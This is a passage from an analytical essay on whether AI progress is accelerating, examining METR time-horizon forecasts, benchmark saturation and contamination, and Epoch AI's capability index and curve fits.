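and its growth rate is therefore k − x/α, which falls to zero at the last turning point. So growth should slow down well before the final curve flattens, unless new components keep arriving. Reasoning arrived at about the right moment, since the first reasoning model came out two months before the fitted turning point for base models. On this account, anyone who extends METR's straight line into the future is betting that developers will keep making breakthroughs on time.

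Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their two-part model is thin. They tested each curve on the same 15 AI models they had fitted it to, and their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential. It also assumes that its two parts multiply, which they call plausible but unvalidated. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and say they aim to show how fragile existing forecasts are.

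Their comparison of errors is even weaker. The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, the two-part model 204 and METR's exponential 340. When they replaced the S-curves in the two-part model with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, even though that version can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero. The errors must therefore depend on how they fitted each curve as well as on its shape.

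They also fitted the single curve to minutes instead of their logarithms. A five-minute error is small compared with GPT-5's time horizon of 138 minutes, but about as large as GPT-4's. The curve therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models.

Better curve fitting might not solve the problem, and results from later models are a better test of which curve is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a reason for rejecting S-curves: when only the early part of the curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes, including a straight line, an accelerating curve and an S-curve with a ceiling, and concludes that the choice depends mostly on what the forecaster already believes.

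### How the forecast has fared

The single curve gives the more testable prediction because its ceiling can be calculated. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point, which here is June 2025. That date falls between the releases of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which METR had measured at 94 and 109 minutes. The curve's mean squared error is 27, so it typically misses by about five minutes and should pass near 100 minutes in June. Its ceiling is therefore roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

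| Model | METR's test suite | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | original | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4.8 | 1.8–21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | enlarged | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, METR (2026) made a correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The values for the enlarged suite come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and are not directly comparable with the ceiling.

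Claude Opus 4.5 was above the 3.3-hour ceiling on both suites, but its intervals are wide enough to include the ceiling. The model is not among the 15 in Ge and colleagues' paper, although METR had published its first estimate for the model seven weeks before the paper's date. Opus 4.6, which METR added eleven days after that date, is much harder to reconcile with the curve because even the bottom of its interval is above 3.3 hours. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase the new suite produced for any model, brings it to 5.2 hours, still just below that interval.

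Errors in the human working times are unlikely to explain why the single curve failed. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such an error would shift the curve's ceiling and the later models' horizons together.

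Some evidence also suggests that the recent gains were harder than the earlier ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. The best measured horizon reached twelve hours within another year, although a slowdown would have been unsurprising.

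So the single curve has failed, at least as a forecast of time horizons. *Position*, the version of the paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, still claims that the turning point has passed, and has a firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

This failure doesn't refute the two-part model, which stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026. Extended from the 173 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that trend reaches just under four hours in February 2026. The result for Opus 4.6 was three times as high, exceeding both forecasts. An underestimate counts more against a model that predicts a slowdown, but it doesn't show whether the slowdown will come.

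In the two-part model, reasoning is halfway to its ceiling in June 2026, so further improvements in reasoning can at most double the time horizon from that point. Base models might add a little more. The exponential trend would pass this limit around January 2027 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or in October 2026 if it doubles every four.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's first large update since the two forecasts diverged. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on a new set of tasks, many of them far longer than the old ones. That counts against the two-part model, but only a few months have passed and METR has changed its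 tasks again. A cleaner test would run models from before and after June 2026 on the same long tasks and check whether monthly gains shrink.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the whole approach. He grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but argues that forecasters are bad at guessing when. The United Nations has repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, with a new type replacing each one that reached its limit. It finally stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for something better. Alexander wants anyone who predicts a ceiling for AI to explain what will cause it.

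When no explanation is available, Alexander proposes assuming by default that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which gives it around seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two (1 − 7/9). The result depends heavily on the starting date. On the ECI, the present rate of progress began in September 2024, so the same rule gives an even chance that the rate will change within about two more years, and progress could either speed up or slow down.

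### One profession at a time

David Hugh-Jones argues in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) that AI may have to learn each profession separately, even if general methods keep improving. He thinks neural networks can probably do anything people can, and that the difficulty is training them. Training on text taught models many skills at once, because the internet covers a huge range of subjects in the same format. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this advantage, because a plumber's tasks are very different from an actuary's.

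Much of what professionals know is also tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people acquire through practice and don't write down. A list of theorems doesn't include the tricks mathematicians use to find proofs, and negotiators and managers rely on tacit knowledge even more. Some professional knowledge is local. A town planner who moves from Leeds to Bristol has to learn about a new place, and a trader who changes hedge funds may have to learn a different approach to trading.

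People spend years specialising, so Hugh-Jones expects AI to need something similar even if it reasons better than any person. He thinks AI that can reason and learn as well as people could come long before AI that can do every job as well as they can.

Time horizons measure little of this kind of knowledge, because METR deliberately uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

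AI's success rate varies widely between research tasks, even inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working without help succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark results would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Familiarity with the work might explain a tenfold gap, since specialists can be that much faster than the skilled newcomers who set METR's times. The rest is probably related to messier tasks, though Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

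But uneven skill doesn't prove that AI learns each skill separately. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, starting from very different levels. We would expect a common trend if general ability lifted every field at once, but it could also appear if developers were training models in all of those fields at the same time.

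AI could also learn professions quickly even if it had to learn each one separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each profession requires $200 million of its own practice data and no skill carries over between professions. A developer with $1 billion a year could add five professions in the first year. If its budget doubled every year, it could add ten in the second and twenty in the third. The time between new professions would keep shrinking until the budget stopped growing or the remaining professions became much more expensive. Hugh-Jones's argument therefore implies a slow pace only where practice is costly, feedback takes a long time, or employers won't share what their staff know.

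AI could also lower the cost by designing the practice tasks itself, which is the best reply to Hugh-Jones from those who expect progress to compound. But according to Newsroom America, METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A practice task doesn't have to meet the standard of a METR evaluation, but its designer still has to know what good work looks like in the profession the task is for, and much of that knowledge is tacit.

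## How soon AI masters new tests

People who expect AI to match human skills at shorter and shorter intervals most often cite test scores. AI systems once took decades to reach human level on a new test, and now they often take a year or two. The dates behind this claim are mostly sound, but they depend on which tests people chose and how they defined the start and finish.

### From beginner to champion

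AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, worked out when computers entered the range of human performance on several tasks and when they reached the top of it.

| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956: Arthur Samuel's program beats novices | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: Rybka's rating passes the best human's | about 49 |
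| Go | before 1987: programs outplay beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| Spotting diabetic eye disease | 1996: an algorithm comes close to eye doctors | 2016: Google's algorithm draws level with them | 20 |
| StarCraft | 1998: simple bots can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a leading professional | about 20 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | 2012: AlexNet passes untrained people | 2015: a deeper network passes a trained person | 3 |

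These dates involve a good deal of judgement. Chess players' Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a human record of 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, based on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that puts a program from that year at about 800 without naming a source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2,902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. Depending on which dates are used, crossing the human range took between 40 and 56 years.

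These ratings also suggest that chess programs improved at a nearly constant rate. The best rating rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020, when it reached 3,558. This suggests that computers took half a century to cross the human range in chess because that range is wide.

The dates for the other games are no more certain. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes its own data as somewhat unreliable. Chinook won its title only because the champion, Marion Tinsley, fell ill and withdrew after six draws. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) had to use informed guesses about the early programs because they seldom played in tournaments.

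StarCraft is a fast strategy video game. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its date for when AI entered the human range on private conversations with people who write bots for the game. It sets the end of the range at high professional level, which is below superhuman. AlphaStar, built by Google's DeepMind, beat a player who apparently ranked 13th on that year's professional circuit. Many observers objected that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. The next year AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, which Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes as better than all but the very best humans.

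ImageNet has by far the shortest crossing, and its endpoints are also the closest together. It is a large collection of photographs, and an answer is correct if the right label is among five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated the untrained level by having the researchers and a few friends try the task. The five scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet reached 84.7% in 2012, above the median but below the best of the five. Image classifiers had existed for at least 14 years by then. The upper endpoint is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of training, because nobody labels photographs competitively.

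But AI doesn't always cross a narrow range of human performance quickly. The first algorithm for diabetic eye disease found 88% of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of the healthy ones, while eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%. Google's algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4% in late 2016. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives the crossing time as about ten years, but the two algorithms are twenty years apart.

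The intervals in the table get shorter roughly in order of starting date, but they show no such trend in order of finishing date: 38 years, 49, 3, 20, over 30, and about 20. Part of the apparent shortening comes from when the data was collected. AI Impacts compiled most of these histories in 2020, so a crossing that started in 2012 could be listed as finished only if it had taken eight years or less.

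In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) used chess and Go to argue that AI crosses the human range slowly. She reasoned that if narrow systems take decades to cross it, general AI will probably also take a while to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. She allowed that general AI might be different. Doubling a chess program's hardware added 30 to 60 Elo points, while she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300.

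### The chart of closing gaps

The best-known picture of shrinking intervals comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, who were introducing a website where people write test questions designed to fool a model. They wrote that models used to need decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, and now routinely did so within a few years. Their chart has one line per benchmark and puts all of them on the same scale:

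plotted score = (X − H) / |S − H|

Here X is a model's score, H is the human score, and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0. If the best score in that paper was 60% and people score 90%, a later model that scores 80% appears at −0.33.

This scale makes different benchmarks comparable, but it doesn't show how far the first model was from human level. If the first model scored 87% on a test and people scored 90%, a gain of three points raises the line as much as a gain of thirty points on a test where the first model started thirty points below people. A steep line can therefore mean that models improved quickly or that the first model was already close to human level.

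The human score, drawn as a line at zero, is also less reliable than it looks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, checked how researchers had measured it for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks that succeeded GLUE, and for the reading test SQuAD. On one SuperGLUE task, people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while models answered all of them. On another, the workers earned $3.60 an hour. Some answer keys were also wrong. One passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key marks "true" for the question of whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. A careful reader loses a point there, but a model can give the expected answer by picking up accidental patterns in the training examples. By 2023 the human entry had dropped to 23rd place on the GLUE ranking.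 When the human score is set too low, a model's line crosses zero too early.

In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post for the company Contextual AI, Kiela and three colleagues added newer tests. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) lists twelve benchmarks in the updated data, nine of which use text or computer code. The other three, which cover handwriting, recorded speech and photographs, are the oldest. *Dynatask* (2022) puts the lifetimes of these three at several years, compared with about a year for the text tests SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. Because the newer tests also cover different material, the move to text may explain some of the decrease in lifetimes.

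Kiela and his colleagues also noticed that the newer lines were slightly less steep. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a model on thousands of practice examples from a benchmark before testing it. Afterwards, they increasingly tested models that had seen only a few examples, or none. Declerck and colleagues compared the two approaches on COPA, where a model picks the more plausible of two alternatives. The best specialised system scored 99.4%, while ChatGPT, without special training, scored 58%, barely better than guessing. Much of the fast progress in the original chart came from training models for the particular test.

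Twelve well-known benchmarks are also a small and unusual sample. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, only about half of which had results from three or more dates. Among the 1,079 histories with enough records to analyse, 460 showed steady growth, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time, then jumped suddenly. Some benchmarks levelled off because models had reached the ceiling, and others because researchers had lost interest or run out of methods. Ott and colleagues confirmed that many benchmarks, especially recent ones, approached saturation quickly, but they found no clear pattern for predicting the next jump. Their source included only about a third of the record results.

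### From GLUE to research mathematics

Newer tests are much harder than those on the original chart. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, ARC-AGI-2 contains puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of math problems.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Later result | Months to later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | below human level | above human level | under 12 |
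| SuperGLUE | 2019 | below human level | above human level | 12–18 |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | low single digits | saturated | 24 |
| GPQA | late 2023 | 39% | 88% | about 12 |
| CORE-Bench | 2024 | about 20% | saturated | 15 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | under 5% | far below human level at the end of 2025 | under 12 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% | 14 |

The GPQA and ARC-AGI-2 figures come from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the human results. Experts with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. On ARC-AGI-2, 62% of human attempts succeeded. AI's low score on ARC-AGI-2 no longer reflects the best systems, since the ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026.

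The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores are for different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced the set from 50 to 43. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%.

Every test in this table lasted about one to two years, except ARC-AGI-2, which models had not mastered by the later result, and that time has not been getting shorter. Models passed GLUE in under a year, and seven years later they took 14 months to pass the FrontierMath tier. The large drop came earlier, around the time language models began learning from huge amounts of general text before any training for a particular test. Ott and colleagues also found a slight cluster of large gains on language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019.

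A steady lifetime would still be impressive if each test were harder than the last, because AI would have to learn faster each time, as in the earlier worked example. But benchmark designers choose how hard to make the next test after seeing what models can already do.

### How designers choose the distance

AI reaches human level on a test in half the time if it learns twice as fast, or if the first models start half as far below human level.

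Test designers have good reasons to aim only moderately above what current models can do. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of testing, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that a question is most useful for comparing models when its difficulty is close to what the best of them can manage, because the leading models all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. They also assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the one before, because few experts can write the harder questions. On that assumption, a designer with a limited budget will aim only a little above the current models, which will soon master the test even if AI is learning at a constant rate.

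*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tests on which the leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, suggests going further, with questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero. Most of the newer tests in the table did start with low scores, so high starting scores can't explain why those tests lasted such a short time.

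But we can't tell from a low first score how much a model must improve to master a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves every problem below its own level of ability, and that its ability rises by 10 points a year. If the problems are spread evenly over 50 points of difficulty, the score takes four and a half years to climb from 5% to 95%. If they span only 10 points, the same climb takes less than eleven months. A test made up only of a field's hardest problems may well be bunched like this. Its scores would then stay near zero for a long time and rise quickly once models reached the right level, which matches the 241 histories in Ott and colleagues' data that stayed flat before a jump.

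Developers also work specifically to pass a new test. They can buy similar practice problems, reward a model for solving them, and choose the version that scores best. This is learning too, but the gain may not extend beyond problems of that type. Kiela and colleagues report on models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The same models couldn't exceed 50% on later rounds of a new version, for which people had written examples to fool models. The 50% therefore understates how the models would do on ordinary sentences, but it does show that the original scores overstated their general skill.

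### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Some models have seen the questions before. The corrected code for bugs in SWE-bench is often public. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models could name the file containing a bug from the bug report alone, and were right far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others. They also cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak checks had inflated the success rate severalfold, which would make the test seem to be mastered sooner than it was.

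Faulty questions can have the opposite effect, because a model that answers correctly can't get a perfect score. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is wrong for 6.5% of its questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

Both faults occurred in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the automatic checks for at least 59% of these rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that had memorised the expected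 solution could pass a faulty check that would reject an equally good programmer's correct solution, so the last few points of a high score partly measured exposure to the benchmark.

### Which tests last

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 text benchmarks that developers commonly use, to find features that protect a test from saturation. The paper also counts a benchmark as saturated when it no longer separates the leading models, but the ceiling is the highest score so far, not a perfect score or human performance. A benchmark can therefore saturate below human level, or still separate models that score well above it.

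They measured saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the uncertainty in their scores:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

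The share of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in that calculation, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. Their method treats the test as having only 20 questions, which gives a high index of 0.84. Using all 400 gives an index of 0.03. When they used the full number on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half were saturated.

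Older benchmarks were only slightly more likely to be saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If every test took the same long time to saturate, few of the young ones should be saturated, so the high share among them fits the idea that new tests saturate quickly. But Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers were still reporting. Many older tests had probably saturated and dropped out of use before the study, which would make old tests look slower to saturate than they were. The study also used a single snapshot of scores, so it doesn't show when each benchmark became saturated.

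Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly a product of the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower value for the same gap. The finding is still useful to designers, because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age. One of the study's examples of a durable benchmark was ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model now scores 97.5% on it.

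Several popular precautions made no clear difference. Tests with written answers were no more resistant to saturation than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests seemed more resistant, but they were on average 16 months newer. Keeping the questions secret showed no benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to rule one out. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more often saturated, but they were also older.

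### Faster learning, a higher start or better aim

All three explanations probably apply to the original chart. Models improved, some began close to a human score that researchers had set too low, and developers trained models for each test. Nobody has separated these effects, and the chart's scale omits the information needed to do it.

Higher starting scores are a weaker explanation for the recent tests, because AI began near the bottom of the scale on most of them. Better-aimed training certainly contributed, as did leaked questions in some cases, but these can't be the whole explanation, because AI has also improved quickly on problems that nobody had seen. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems for school pupils every year, so its difficulty doesn't depend on what AI can do. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points, but they needed days of computing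 and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first. In 2025, its Gemini Deep Think scored 35, working from the ordinary text within the human time limit, and the organisers certified the result.

Margondai and colleagues conclude from such cases that AI often goes from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. The evidence supports this for well-defined problems with checkable answers. It also supports a large fall since the 1990s in how long AI takes to master a new test, but it does not show that this time is still falling. The time has held steady at one to two years since 2018, which could be because AI and test difficulty have advanced together, or because designers have set each new test about the same distance ahead of a steadily improving field.

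## Whether the overall rate of improvement has risen

How long a single test lasts before AI saturates it depends partly on how hard its designers made it, so we can't use it to judge whether AI as a whole is improving faster. General scores, which combine many tests or tasks, can keep rising after individual tests saturate. Most of them have risen faster since 2024 than before. It remains disputed whether the rate of improvement rose once or is still rising.

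### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Models from different years have few useful tests in common, because old models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and new ones get nearly everything right on easy ones. The method therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using one formula:

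score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the slope α is large, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model scores 80% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1.5, and a newer model scores 60% on a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5. Both benchmarks have a slope of 4. Solving the formula for capability gives

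C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

which is 1.5 + 0.35 = 1.85 for the older model and 2.5 + 0.10 = 2.60 for the newer one. The newer model is well ahead despite its lower score. The formula also predicts the two missing results: the older model would score about 7% on the hard benchmark, and the newer one about 99% on the easy one.

In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance either, so software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two. The results have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets the ECI of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150. In the paper these models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and the two invented models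 would be about 18 points apart.

The formula doesn't use dates or computing power, so a steady trend in the ECI isn't built into the method. But it assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

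### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR starts with people. It has them attempt its tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β shows how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

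METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first length is about 3.4 doublings longer than the second, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over that range, which gives a β of about 0.4. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds by about a third. The model should succeed on about 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 31% of tasks four times as long. Because success declines gradually with length, the model will fail many tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and complete some that are much longer.

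The human times are the weakest part of the calculation. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But an error that changes every task's estimated time by the same proportion would not affect the doubling time.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short, so METR has underestimated both the horizons of the newest models and how fast horizons have grown.

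Witkin's other objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. Software has to be able to score them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few include a penalty for mistakes. This is a good reason not to read a five-hour horizon as the ability to do any five-hour job. It affects the question of acceleration only if the gap between test tasks and real work has changed over time.

### Eight curves and four measures

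Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful attempt so far to establish the shape of the trend. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML, the coding benchmark that allows only five attempts. The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, MathArena, and mock papers for an American school competition.

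| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | stays constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | can jump to a new level and a new constant rate |
| Bent line | a line with at most one bend | can change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c · ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount every year |
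| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, at a speed that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | grows by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a simple one, even when it forecasts badly. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. It then added the next model and repeated the process until it had used all the data. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

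Epoch AI also tested how robust the ranking was by leaving out single data points, or a tenth of the days at a time, and checking whether another curve then beat the overall winner. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best performers.

The choice of models could also have affected the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record on release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, one by holding the best score constant between releases and the other by joining the records with straight lines, which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

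For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models made the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single line for all models made the best predictions.

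The reasoning split was chosen partly in hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, couldn't have known to draw a second line. The result supports using two lines to describe past progress, but it doesn't help predict when a third might begin.

Agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, and many models appear in all three. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The WeirdML result is consistent with this, since recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits.

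### One break, several dates

Epoch AI's ECI figures of November 2026 still fit two straight lines, rising 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without. Developers kept releasing non-reasoning models after September 2024, so the two types can be compared at the same point in time. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, has an ECI of 137. Two days later, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that scores 147.

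Within a few months, developers had expanded reinforcement learning, given models more computing power for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI can't tell how much each change contributed to those ten points. The index also doesn't account for price, so a model that gets a higher score by thinking for much longer counts as a better model.

Other analyses date the speed-up earlier. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Ho and colleagues also date the change to April 2024, when the frontier's yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. This was five months before the first reasoning model, which might suggest that something else had already sped up progress.

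The early date may come from the method, though. A bent line has two halves that meet, so it can't show a sudden jump. Suppose the score rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 4 points in September 2024 and then rises by 14 points a year. If we extend the second line backwards, the 4-point gap shrinks by 8 points a year, so the lines meet half a year before the jump, in March 2024. A bent line fitted to this record would tend to put the bend several months too early. An April break is therefore compatible with a speedup that began with reasoning models in September.

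### Why METR's doubling times differ

METR's time horizons also show a speedup, but its size depends heavily on the starting date. These are METR's figures from January 2026:

| Period | Doubling time (days) | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 | 6.4 | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 | 4.3 | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 | 2.9 | 17-fold |

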